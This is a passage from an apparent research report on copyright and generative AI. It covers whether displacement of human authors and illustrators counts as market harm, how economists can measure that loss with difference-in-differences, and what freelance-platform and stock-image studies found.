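If generated romances cut every romance author's income by 10%, the loss would fall on authors whose books the developer copied, authors whose books it did not copy, and authors who publish their first novel next year. Only the first group could recover damages in a copyright lawsuit, and they would recover them for a loss that their own books barely helped to cause, since each book is a tiny part of the training data.

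A win for copyright holders might not stop the displacement. Senftleben points out that developers who lose a training exception can use openly available material or license a few large collections. Their models may still imitate a broad range of work, while most of the authors who lose income receive nothing. The opt-out in EU law has the same limitation. An illustrator who withholds her drawings of foxes from training can still lose commissions to a model trained on other people's drawings of foxes.

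The article on functional substitution rejects the opt-out for a different reason. It argues that requiring a machine-readable reservation comes close to imposing a formality, and Berne forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities.

These arguments weaken the case for answering dilution with a right to refuse training, and strengthen the case for a collective remedy. They don't prove that a collective loss is legally irrelevant, because the fourth factor directs a court to consider the effect of the use, and a use can have an effect even when a lawsuit is a clumsy way to deal with it.

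### Two middle positions

Senftleben still wants authors to be compensated. He would consider displacement under the third condition, unreasonable prejudice, where payment can reduce the harm to an acceptable level. A developer could then train without permission but would have to contribute to a fund or a collecting society, which would pay authors. If providers passed on the cost, generated work would also become more expensive, and human creators could compete more easily.

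Competition in style can count under the third condition even if authors have no right to be free of it, probably because that condition protects legitimate interests, which can be broader than rights. The author's interest here is in receiving a share when someone uses her work to build a competitor, and one can accept that interest without giving her a right to block competition.

His argument for payment is harder to reconcile with *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test*, where he argues that an opt-out also eliminates the risk of unreasonable prejudice. If so, a country with an effective opt-out would not strictly need a levy to satisfy the test, though it could still choose one. But opt-outs are a weak protection against displacement, which is a good reason to prefer his argument for payment.

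American law has no equivalent of this solution. A judge can find that training is fair use, in which case the developer owes nothing, or that it infringes, but cannot declare it fair on condition that the developer pays a levy.

Sag offers a different compromise, accepting that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. He thinks technical copying is usually fair when it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience. The word "expressive" therefore suggests a narrower category than dilution. It would cover people using the model to get, indirectly, what they valued in a particular author's expression, but not a general increase in the number of competing books.

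### Three cases

These positions can be tested on three examples of AI output that contain no protected expression from an existing work: a romance story with a familiar plot, an illustration in a living illustrator's style, and a news summary.

| Position | Romance novel in a familiar formula | Picture in a living illustrator's style | Summary that replaces a news article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional substitution | Counts if demand for human romances falls | Counts if demand falls across the segment, not just for her | Counts if demand for news articles falls |
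| Senftleben | No conflict with normal exploitation, but may justify payment for training | Same | Same |
| U.S. Department of Justice | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count against training |

#### The romance novel

A writer asks a model for a story about a duke, a fake engagement and a disapproving aunt, then sells it online. The plot is a stock one, so nobody owns it.

This case suits functional substitution well. Romance is a recognisable segment, many readers buy several books a month, and some of them may not care who wrote the next one. But it is also the case where an individual author would find it hardest to show that copying her novel mattered. If lesser-known authors lose the most readers, as Chhabria expected, the authors who lose most may be those whose books contributed least to the model. Senftleben's approach handles this better than a lawsuit by Quinn would,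 provided that the fund does not pay most of its money to the most famous authors.

#### The illustrator's style

A publisher types an illustrator's name into a generator and asks for a badger in her style. The image has loose ink outlines and pale washes, but no pose, character or composition from any of her books.

The connection between copying and loss is much clearer here than in the romance case. A model that had never processed her pictures, or close imitations of them, probably could not respond usefully to her name. Sag's exception seems to apply, because the publisher wants what is distinctive about one person's work. The argument would be even stronger if a company advertised new pictures in her style.

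Yet her loss might not count as functional substitution, because she could lose all her commissions while demand for picture-book illustration as a whole stayed the same. Her lawyer could define the segment as pictures in her style, but then a single human imitator could also displace a whole segment, and the test would no longer distinguish AI from ordinary competition.

The objections remain serious. A human artist may legally paint the badger for the same publisher, and Japan's guidance expressly says that demand lost because of a shared style is not unreasonable prejudice. Most of her loss is also in commissions, so a judge who wanted to help her would find it easier to count lost reprint fees, if she could show that publishers were generating imitations instead of paying to reprint her pictures.

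#### The news summary

A reader asks a chatbot what happened at last night's council meeting. The chatbot fetches a local newspaper's report and restates the facts in new words, and the reader never visits the newspaper's website.

Two of the usual objections fail here. The loss falls on a single identifiable article, so the singular "work" is no obstacle. The provider also cannot defend itself by separating training from output, because the chatbot copied that article to produce this answer. An old training set does not cover last night's meeting, so the chatbot had to fetch the article, and the Justice Department's statement about training does not excuse that.

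The rule that nobody owns facts remains, and it is very strong here. The EFF relies on the Google Books decision, in which the court disregarded sales lost because snippets supplied facts. The EFF also says that blind people often find AI summaries easier to use than websites. If a summary also repeats the reporter's particular wording or arrangement, the loss becomes direct substitution, and all sides agree that such a loss can count.

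Functional substitution could count even the loss from a purely factual summary. That goes too far for a copyright rule, because it would come close to letting the first newspaper to report a fact charge everyone who repeats it. The newspaper's real complaint is that it paid a reporter to attend the meeting and the chatbot's provider did not. A separate right for press publishers, or a contract for access to new articles, addresses that cost more directly.

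The position a court adopts also determines what evidence it needs. Under the Justice Department's view, the court compares outputs with protected works and can ignore sales lost to anything dissimilar. Under functional substitution, the court needs demand figures for a market segment whose boundaries the parties can defend. Under Senftleben's approach, someone has to estimate the loss to set the payment that is meant to make the harm reasonable.

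## Setting up the measurement: market, comparison group and outcome

Two economists can estimate very different losses from the same sales records if they define the market differently, as all illustration or only picture books, or measure different outcomes, such as orders or income. Each side in a lawsuit hires its own economist, so these choices are more believable if the analyst writes them down before seeing any results.

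### The market

An analyst can look for displacement in the sales of one work, the income of one creator, a segment such as picture-book illustration, or a whole freelance platform. A single work fits the wording of the three-step test best, but a book's sales also jump when it wins a prize or a school adopts it, so only a very large effect would stand out. One illustrator's income has the same weakness, because it can fall when she is ill or loses an editor who liked her work. Such events average out across a segment, but someone has to decide what the segment includes. A platform has complete records of its own sales but can't show whether freelancers are selling more or less elsewhere.

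Competition authorities define a market by asking what buyers would switch to if a product became more expensive or worse. The European Commission warns in its 2024 notice on market definition that similar products with the same use may still not be substitutes. It has treated bananas as a separate market from other fresh fruit, and it once put trains and planes between Brussels and London in the same market. So a generated picture of a fox isn't necessarily a substitute for a painted one just because they look alike, and pictures that look quite different may still compete for the same page.

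Economists use two numbers to describe switching between products. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in sales of one good divided by the percentage change in the price of another. When a product loses sales because its price rises or its terms get worse, the diversion ratio is the fraction of those lost sales that goes to a particular rival product. This definition comes from the Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, part of the American merger guidelines.

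The diversion ratio and the cross-price elasticity can give very different impressions of the same behaviour. Suppose illustrators raise their prices by 10% and lose 200 of their 10,000 monthly commissions, and 120 of the lost clients use an image generator instead. The diversion ratio to generators is 60%. If people already generate a million pictures a month, 120 more is an increase of 0.012%, so the cross-price elasticity of generated pictures is only 0.0012. Both figures are accurate, so an economist for the illustrators could report the diversion ratio and one for the developer could report the elasticity.

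The diversion ratio is more useful here because it starts from the illustrators' lost sales. Claims about how many generated pictures replace human ones also need caution. If 1,500 of a million generated pictures each replace a commission, and illustrators would otherwise have had 10,000 orders, they lose 15% of their orders even though 99.85% of the pictures replace no commission.

Both numbers are hard to estimate for generative AI because many generators are free or sold for a flat subscription. The usual test of a market's boundary is whether a single seller of everything inside it could profitably raise prices by 5% to 10%. The European Commission accepts that this test is difficult to apply to free products.

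The launch of a new product is often better evidence, provided that the records show which products lost sales to it. The Commission adds that reactions to a launch may not reveal how customers would respond to a smaller change. This is not a problem for measuring displacement, because the launch is the event being studied, but it would matter for predicting the effect of a levy, which might raise the price of generated pictures only slightly.

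An analyst can also ask publishers what they would have bought without a generator. Such surveys cost little to run, but a publisher loses nothing by giving a wrong answer. *The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers* proposes combining customer surveys with total sales figures to estimate diversion ratios, which at least ties the answers to actual purchases.

According to the Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, narrow markets can exist inside broad ones, and there may be many proper places to draw the line. The European Commission sometimes leaves a market undefined because every plausible definition would lead to the same conclusion. Copyright analysts should also test several definitions. For example, they can report the loss for animal pictures in picture books, for all picture books and for all illustration, so that a judge can see whether the result depends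 on the narrowest definition. It also helps to use boundaries that someone else drew for another purpose, such as a platform's job categories or the search keywords that Goldberg and Lam (2025) used to divide a stock image marketplace in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*.

In a copyright case, the analyst needs to depart from the competition method in one way, by counting human-made pictures separately from generated ones. If buyers treat the two as interchangeable, a competition authority puts both in one market, where total sales may well grow and hide the illustrators' loss. The analyst also needs to count sales of existing human-made pictures separately from orders for new ones.

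### The outcome

The figures below describe an invented illustration market before and after image generators became common.

| Outcome, per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions to human illustrators | 10,000 | 8,000 | −20% |
| Average price of a commission | $100 | $90 | −10% |
| Total revenue from commissions | $1,000,000 | $720,000 | −28% |
| Illustrators with at least one commission | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
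| Income per working illustrator | $1,000 | $1,029 | +3% |
| New pictures published, human and generated | 50,000 | 200,000 | +300% |
| Views per new picture | 200 | 80 | −60% |

Someone could make AI look harmless by reporting the income of working illustrators or the number of new pictures, or make it look disastrous by reporting views per picture, even though total views have risen from 10 million to 16 million.

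Total revenue is usually the best main outcome for a legal test, because it combines orders and prices and comes closest to the "commercial gains" that the WTO panel asked about. Counting only orders would miss the losses of illustrators who keep their clients by charging less. The average price can even rise when illustrators lose work. If half of all commissions cost $50 and half cost $150, and generators take over all the $50 commissions, the average price rises from $100 to $150 even though no illustrator charges more.

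The other outcomes are useful for different questions. Income per creator matters for deciding who should receive a levy. The number of new works published matters to anyone who thinks copyright exists to encourage new work, though a count that mixes human and generated pictures is weak evidence of whether people are still painting. Attention matters most where it determines pay, as it does on streaming services. A drop in attention may also be an early sign of lost work, since an illustrator whose portfolio nobody sees will probably get fewer commissions later.

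### The comparison group

Revenue in the invented market fell by 28%, but some of that decline might have happened without AI. IPWatchdog's *‘Artificially Intelligent’ Economics of Fair Use* (2025) describes two common ways to isolate the effect of a disputed use: comparing sales before and after the use began, and comparing places or media platforms that had more or less of it. A before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. Comparing places is difficult because the main generators became available in many countries at about the same time. Analysts therefore often compare kinds of work instead, and combine this with the before-and-after comparison.

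Difference-in-differences does this by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group:

estimated effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A is the outcome in the affected group, C is the outcome in the comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. To estimate what the affected group would have earned without AI, the analyst adds the comparison group's change, C₂ − C₁, to the affected group's starting point, A₁. The analyst then subtracts this estimate from what the affected group actually earned, A₂.

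Suppose the comparison group in the invented example is mural painting, which image generators have barely affected because a person still has to paint the wall. Its revenue fell by 5%, from $500,000 to $475,000 a month. Illustration revenue fell by 28%, from $1,000,000 to $720,000, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 23 percentage points. If illustration had also fallen by only 5%, illustrators would have earned $950,000, so their estimated loss is $230,000 a month. This is an estimate of the loss from AI as a technology, and it doesn't show how much of that loss comes from training on particular works.

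#### Parallel trends

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed in the same way if AI had not arrived. The groups do not have to be alike in other respects. Mural painters can earn half as much in total as illustrators, or twice as much, as long as both groups' earnings would have fallen by the same 5% without AI.

"The same way" has to mean either the same percentage or the same number of dollars. Murals lost $25,000. If illustration would also have lost $25,000 without AI, the estimated effect of AI is $255,000 instead of $230,000. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that trends can be parallel in wages but not in the logarithm of wages, which measures proportional change. Percentages usually make more sense for markets of different sizes, but the analyst should choose between the two in advance, because the choice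 changes the estimate by 11%.

Researchers can't test the assumption directly because they can't observe what would have happened to illustration without AI. They usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before AI arrived. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that this check often has little statistical power, so it can easily miss a real difference in trends. Keeping only the comparisons that pass the check can also distort the results.

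One alternative they describe is to assume that the trends diverged no more after AI arrived than they ever did before. If illustration and murals had never drifted more than 4 points apart over a similar period, the loss is between 19 and 27 points, or $190,000 to $270,000 a month. A court should find that range more useful than a single figure with an assurance that the earlier trends looked parallel.

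#### Timing and chance

The method also assumes that nobody reacted to AI before the date the analyst treats as its arrival. If clients postpone commissions when they hear that a generator is coming, the "before" figure will be too low and the loss will look smaller than it is. The marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied announced its policy on generated pictures six months before putting it into effect, so they estimated those months separately.

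The comparison can also mislead when AI arrives in different places at different times. Suppose one platform allows AI-generated pictures in January and a second does so in July, and the analyst uses the first as the comparison group for the second. From July to December, human sales fall by 10% on the second platform but by a further 15% on the first, where generated pictures are still spreading. The analyst would then calculate that AI raised sales on the second platform by 5 percentage points. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden" and note that some standard regressions include them automatically. Comparing each platform only with those that AI has not yet reached avoids the problem.

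The invented example also has only one affected category and one comparison category, and two categories can diverge by chance. Standard methods for calculating the margin of error assume many groups and can perform badly with only a few. Researchers can check for this problem by calculating the same difference for years before AI, or between pairs of categories that AI has not affected. If gaps of 23 points are common in those results, the estimate is very weak evidence that AI had an effect.

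### When AI also affects the comparison group

Besides parallel trends and the absence of early reactions, *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists the assumption that treating one group does not affect the other. This is probably the hardest of the three to satisfy for creative work, because people who lose commissions look for other jobs.

Suppose that some of the displaced illustrators took up mural painting, and that this drove down mural prices and caused the entire 5% fall in mural revenue. Without AI, mural revenue would have stayed at $500,000. By the same reasoning, illustration revenue would have stayed at $1,000,000, so the illustration market has lost $280,000 a month, not $230,000. The original estimate wrongly attributed $50,000 of that loss to causes other than AI. AI also cost the mural market $25,000, which an estimate for illustration alone leaves out.

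*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that this error always runs in the opposite direction to the spillover, so the estimated loss is too small if the comparison group was harmed and too large if it benefited. If companies that saved money on illustration spent some of it on murals, and mural revenue would otherwise have fallen by 10%, the true loss in illustration would be only $180,000. An analyst therefore needs to know the direction of the spillover before calling an estimate conservative.

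A comparison group further from the affected market is less likely to have been affected by AI, but it may also be less comparable. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes this trade-off. Excluding every group that AI might have affected leaves too few comparable ones, while excluding too few keeps affected groups in the comparison and biases the result. Wedding catering, for example, is not exposed to image generators, but there is no reason to expect it to follow the same trend as illustration.

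Butts gives an example of how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The American government offered businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods called Empowerment Zones. One study compared the zones with neighbourhoods that had applied and been rejected, most of them far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both comparisons could be accurate if the programme also helped people living just outside the zones.

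His solution is to sort the comparison areas into rings by distance and estimate the effect in each ring. He notes that distance need not be geographic. In the illustration market, one could measure the distance to another category by how many illustrators had previously sold work in it, and then check whether murals, lettering and photography lost less the further they were from illustration. If the losses fade to nothing, the outermost categories make a reasonable comparison group. If every category has lost revenue, there may be no unaffected group left, and this becomes more likely as AI spreads to more kinds of work. Data from the first years after the generators appeared may therefore remain the cleanest available, though the models were much weaker then.

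### Other errors and how to spot them

The end of the pandemic boom can be mistaken for displacement by AI. If businesses bought an unusual amount of online freelance work during the COVID-19 lockdowns, orders would have fallen afterwards even without AI. A decline suggests this cause if it began before the generators were released, or if it is just as steep in work that AI cannot do. Difference-in-differences removes the effect only if the comparison group had a boom of the same size, so the data should go back to 2019 or earlier to show whether it did.

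Some clients also leave a platform but keep hiring illustrators. A publisher who finds a good illustrator on a freelance site may hire her directly next time to avoid the site's fees, which appears in the site's data as a lost order. If this is happening, established clients will disappear from the platform while illustrators' total income, measured in tax records or surveys, does not fall. A steady rate of departure doesn't bias the estimate when both groups use the same platform, but a rise in the platform's fees might drive away illustration clients faster than others.

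Undisclosed use of AI by sellers has the opposite effect. A seller may accept a commission for a hand-painted picture of a badger, generate it with AI and deliver it as a painting. If sellers did this for 1,000 of the 8,000 remaining commissions in the invented market, orders for human-made pictures fell by 30%, not 20%. The most likely signs are sudden jumps in a seller's output and much shorter delivery times. Goldberg and Lam trusted the labels in their data partly because the marketplace suspends sellers who lie about using AI, but analysts have no such reassurance on many other platforms.

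Software that tries to detect generated pictures can help, but it makes errors of its own. Imagine 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are generated, and a detector that catches 90% of the generated ones and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 900 generated pictures and 450 human ones, so it reports a share of 13.5% when the true share is 10%, and a third of the accused pictures are innocent. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total:

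true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the real share of generated pictures is (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 10%. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate on pictures made before generators existed, because every one that the detector flags is a mistake. The detection rate is harder to keep up to date because it may fall with each new model. If it does, the measured share of generated pictures can shrink while the real share grows.

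Average income can rise even when all sellers lose income, if the lower earners quit and are no longer counted. In the invented market, income per working illustrator rose by 3%, from $1,000 to $1,029. But if the 700 who stayed had been earning $1,200 each and the 300 who left had been earning about $533 each, the stayers' income fell by 14% and the leavers lost all of theirs. A falling number of sellers alongside stable or rising averages is a warning sign of this problem. Researchers can correct for it by following everyone who was selling before AI arrived and counting those who left as earning nothing in this market.

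Workers who leave the original market may find other work, but often not quickly. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticises economic models that only compare the labour market before and after a new technology, because displaced workers go through unemployment and may lack the skills for the jobs available. A study that stops after six months and one that stops after three years can therefore find different losses of personal income from the same event. For a copyright claim, the loss in the original market is the more relevant figure, since the WTO panel refused to reduce a loss even though the injured party had made it up elsewhere.

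Finally, early models are a poor guide to current ones. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most experiments on AI and work used models from OpenAI's GPT family or specialised tools, and that over 70% of them tested simple, well-defined tasks. A study of sales in 2023 measures the effect of image generators that often made obvious errors, such as hands with six fingers. An analyst can check for this problem by splitting the period after AI's arrival at each major model release. If the loss grows with each release, the average over the whole period understates the current loss. The split also matters for liability, because a developer whose model came out in 2025 cannot have caused commissions to disappear in 2023.

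## Measuring displacement in freelance markets

Some of the earliest measurements of displacement come from websites such as Upwork, where a client posts a small job, freelancers bid for it and the client picks one. When a new image generator comes out, a client who needs one picture can use it instead of posting a job. A staff illustrator has a contract and other duties, so a publisher rarely dismisses her that same month. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives much the same reason for studying freelance platforms, which is that ordinary employment statistics may not reflect early use of AI.

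### Jobs, earnings and postings

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the Upwork histories of about 80,000 freelancers, mainly from January 2022 to April 2023. It uses difference-in-differences to compare freelancers in heavily affected occupations with those in less affected ones. For writers, proofreaders and copy editors, the "after" period began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For designers, image editors and artists, it began in April 2022 with DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator.

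Writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings on the platform fell by 5.2%. For image work, monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2%.

The fall in jobs was probably larger than 2%. A typical freelancer on Upwork starts a job only once every two or three months, so most monthly entries in the data are zero. Hui and colleagues used a mathematical transformation that can handle zeros, but with so many of them, the results are hard to interpret as percentages. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month is easier to interpret, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they put at about 10% of its earlier level. The data also exclude anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

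Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost about 9 percentage points more of their earnings than writers without it. In image work the badge made no statistically significant difference, but freelancers who had earned more before April 2022 lost more afterwards. Hui and colleagues call this suggestive evidence and offer several explanations, including that the better freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices, so clients saved more by switching to AI. Judge Chhabria expected lesser-known authors to suffer most from AI competition, and these results are a reason to doubt that the same is true of commissioned work.

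In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) measured what clients asked for instead of what freelancers earned. They took 1.39 million job postings from an unnamed global platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023, and grouped them by the skills clients listed. They used data entry, video services and audio services as the comparison group because they considered this work mainly manual.

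In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, postings for writing, software and engineering fell by 21% relative to postings for manual work, and postings for writing alone fell by 30%. Postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% in the year after image generators became public in July 2022. Demirci and colleagues kept the 21% figure in the published article and added that the shortage of postings increased competition among freelancers.

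They also checked whether AI was the likely cause. Postings fell further in the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT". They found no effect when they repeated the analysis with false release dates.

The 17% for image work is less secure because it depends heavily on the comparison group. On the logarithmic scale that Demirci and colleagues used, average postings fell by 0.36 for graphic design and 0.32 for 3D modelling. In the manual work used for comparison, they fell by 0.25 for data entry, 0.14 for video and 0.07 for audio. Subtracting the average fall in manual work from the average fall in image work leaves about 0.19, which converts to 17%. The fall in graphic design would be about 10% if compared only with data entry, and about 25% if compared only with audio. The comparison gave these two categories equal weight, although audio made up around 1%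 of postings and data entry more than 8%.

Chance could also strongly affect an estimate based on only two affected categories and three comparison categories. Using one alternative method, Demirci and colleagues estimated a fall of about 10% in image work and found no clear fall in 3D modelling. Postings are also an imperfect measure of paid work, since clients in their data hired someone for as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted.

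Teutloff and colleagues (2025) used about 3 million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 to separate skills that AI can replace from skills that it complements. A later review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, including Teutloff, reports that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for some complementary skills rose. Combining the two groups would hide most of the writers' loss. Demand for novices fell even in work that AI complements, so beginners are at risk as well as the top-rated freelancers who had losses on Upwork.

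### The disagreement over image work

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied 1.6 million jobs posted on an unnamed platform between September 2021 and August 2023. They divided most of these jobs into 1,082 small submarkets and compared those that needed skills close to what language models can do (the "exposed" submarkets) with those that did not. After ChatGPT's release, postings in the exposed submarkets fell by 22.1% and the value of completed contracts by 31.5%. (These falls are about 20% and 27% when converted from logarithms as Demirci and colleagues did.) Contract value fell further than postings, so counting postings alone would have understated the loss.

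For text and code, then, Liu and colleagues roughly agree with Demirci and colleagues. But they found no significant change in image work.

The periods studied are part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues ran two tests on image work. One covered only the first few months after July 2022, when few clients had tried an image generator. The other ran until August 2023 but compared work before and after ChatGPT's release, so its "before" period included four months when image generators were already available. This would make any effect look smaller.

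The studies also cover different categories of work. Liu and colleagues appear to have counted any skill set that included image output, which could bring in jobs where the image was a minor part. Demirci and colleagues looked only at graphic design and 3D modelling, while Hui and colleagues followed people who sold design, image editing or art.

The comparison groups have even less in common. Liu and colleagues compared image work with submarkets that have little to do with language models but could still be affected by image generators. Demirci and colleagues used data entry, video and audio, and their own figures show that the choice of comparison group matters a lot.

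A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a real fall. In the shorter test by Liu and colleagues, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 8%, and in the longer test from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 1%. A small fall like the one on Upwork would be within both ranges. The 17% estimate is outside both, but the alternative estimate of about 10% is within the longer test's range.

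| Study | Data end | Comparison group | Text work | Image work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | April 2023 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2023 | Data entry, video and audio postings | Writing postings −30% | Postings −17% |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2023 | Submarkets less related to language models | Postings −22%, including programming | No significant change |

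*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancers in Kenya, treats the disagreement between Liu and Hui as a sign that freelance work is hard to measure in fine detail. That seems right. Read cautiously, all three studies together suggest that early image generators reduced orders by about 5% to 15%. The evidence of a fall in orders is much stronger for writing, because all of the studies found one.

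These are early effects of weak models. All the data end by September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and in both the Hui and the Liu data the effect was still growing when the data ended. The studies are good evidence that displacement had begun, but we can infer little from them about how large it is now.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Upwork

More recent data come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026), which compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. Three of the report's six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies have a stake in the subject.

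Each of 63 categories of work has a ratio, which is its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 divided by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. If ChatGPT replaces freelancers, categories with high ratios should lose share on Upwork and categories with low ratios should gain it. This happened in 43 categories. Another 14 lost share despite low ratios, and 6 gained share despite high ones.

Content writing fits the pattern well. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for it fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. In the year to early 2026, its share of all postings dropped from about 1.8% to 1.3%. Video and animation postings, by contrast, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Art and illustration, the category closest to picture books, slipped from about 1.2% to 1.1% of all postings in the year to early 2026.

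The design is descriptive, and Chin and colleagues say that it does not identify a causal effect. They have no comparison group to show what would have happened to content writing without ChatGPT. They also report shares, and a category's share can fall while its postings increase if other categories grow faster.

Still, if ChatGPT use and Upwork demand were unrelated, only about half of the categories would fit the pattern, so 43 is more than chance would normally produce. Both measures use a category's Upwork share in early 2023, but this overlap does not create the pattern either. An unusually low share would give the category a high ratio and then make it seem to grow, which is the opposite of what substitution would produce.

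The authors' employers gave them little reason to exaggerate substitution, which makes the writing figures more believable. OpenAI is asking a court in New York to disregard losses of this kind, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates new work. The report gives that idea a lot of space, noting for instance that AI-related jobs have budgets about 52% higher than other jobs in the same category and month. Yet it also suggests that people use ChatGPT for drafts "that they would otherwise commission from a freelancer". A lawyer for the writers would want to quote that, but it is an interpretation of the figures that nobody checked with the clients.

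The growth of video work could also bias attempts to repeat the earlier studies. Demirci and colleagues included video services in their comparison group. If cheap AI tools have since increased demand for human video editors, a new study that used the same comparison group would overstate the losses in illustration.

### Losses that a count of postings misses

A client can post the same job as before and pay less for it. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One said that when she asks clients why their offers are low, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." That threat can lower her fee even if the client never uses AI. Another said his community had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but designers there now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template websites and AI.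 Three of the 30 described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how AI can lower fees but not how often it does.

A job can also shrink without disappearing. In *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), freelancers report that clients now generate a first draft themselves and hire a person to correct it, for less than they once paid for an original. A count of job postings misses this change because it records one job both before and after. Rajpal's evidence is an unfinished interview study and a comparison with translators, many of whom moved from translating to correcting machine translations for lower pay.

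Average budgets for exposed work rose, which seems to count against displacement, but the rise may only reflect the loss of the cheapest jobs. Demirci and colleagues found that the maximum budget for exposed work rose by 5.7% among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found that postings fell by about 26% in low-budget submarkets and 17% in high-budget ones, after the same conversion from logarithms.

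Freelancers also change the kind of work they seek. A 2026 study by Yiu and others, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, found that freelancers more exposed to AI shifted away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, as far as their skills allowed. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) reports that an earlier version of that study found people applying for a wider variety of jobs in search of new niches.

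Switching to another kind of work seems to help freelancers who can do it. In the Liu data, freelancers who shifted towards programming had no significant loss of earnings, while those who depended on exposed work and did not shift lost about a fifth. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of switching, since those who switched mostly had better ratings and earnings to begin with. Upwork's own figures, reported in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), show that freelancers who do a substantial amount of coding earn 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022.

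An illustrator who retrains as a programmer may end up with the same income as before, but her loss in the illustration market still counts for a copyright claim.

### Lost commissions and lost sales

All of these studies measure payment for new work. Suppose an illustrator earns $1,000 a month, $800 from commissions and $200 from reprints of her existing pictures. If AI reduces her commission income by 17%, she loses $136. The platform data don't cover the $200 from reprints. That income might last because publishers want those particular pictures, or it might collapse because generated ones are cheaper. Yet it is the income that copyright most clearly protects, since it comes from existing works that a developer may have copied.

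Much of the lost $136 is payment for labour, and some of the work in these studies hardly involves copyright. Hui and colleagues counted proofreaders and copy editors among their writers, and Demirci and colleagues included software and engineering in their 21%. A proofreader who loses a job loses income but usually owns no rights in the text she would have corrected. Many of the freelancers may also never have made anything that ended up in a training dataset.

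Commissions for original pictures and texts are a harder case, but there is a decent argument that they belong to the normal exploitation of a work. A publisher that orders a picture needs the right to print it, so the fee normally pays for a licence or a transfer of copyright as well as the work. Many illustrators therefore earn money by selling their exclusive rights before they make the picture, which fits the WTO panel's definition of exploitation. A stock photographer makes the picture first and sells it later, and it would be odd if copyright law protected the photographer's income but not the illustrator's because of that difference.

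A developer cannot have copied a picture that an illustrator has not yet painted. Her copyright in an earlier picture of a fox also never entitled her to the publisher's next order, because the publisher could always have hired someone else. If lost orders counted as lost exploitation of the earlier picture, copyright in one picture would start to protect her against losing future jobs.

Some commissions depend on an existing work. If a publisher wants a sequel about the same recognisable fox, other artists generally cannot draw it without permission, so part of the fee pays for the original character. But a generator that supplies this fox has probably copied protected expression, in which case the loss is direct substitution, which counts anyway. The platform studies do not separate sequels from other orders.

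On balance, lost commissions are weak evidence of a conflict with normal exploitation. They are better evidence of unreasonable prejudice, which would make the platform studies useful for setting the kind of levy Senftleben proposes. The studies could also help show the fall in demand that functional substitution requires.

American law presents a similar problem, because the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for, or value of, "the copyrighted work". An illustrator could argue that her old pictures are valuable partly because they bring in new orders. A court might accept that if she could show clients who used to find her through those pictures now generate imitations of them. A 17% fall in postings for graphic design and 3D modelling would not establish this. To show a loss of reprint fees, she would need other records, such as royalty statements and licences for the pictures from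 before and after the generators arrived.

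## Measuring displacement in illustration markets

Stock image marketplaces record income from licensing existing pictures, which freelance platforms do not. Goldberg and Lam studied a marketplace where businesses, bloggers and journalists pay a monthly subscription to use a set number of images. Artists there get 33% of the net price of each licence.

### Sales on a stock image marketplace

The marketplace announced in December 2022 that it would admit AI-generated pictures, and began doing so about six months later. For legal reasons, it did not allow these pictures to show real brands, such as Tesla or Starbucks. This gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group on the same site. They treated 1,841 narrow search terms as small markets and compared the 395 branded terms with the rest, such as "tennis ball".

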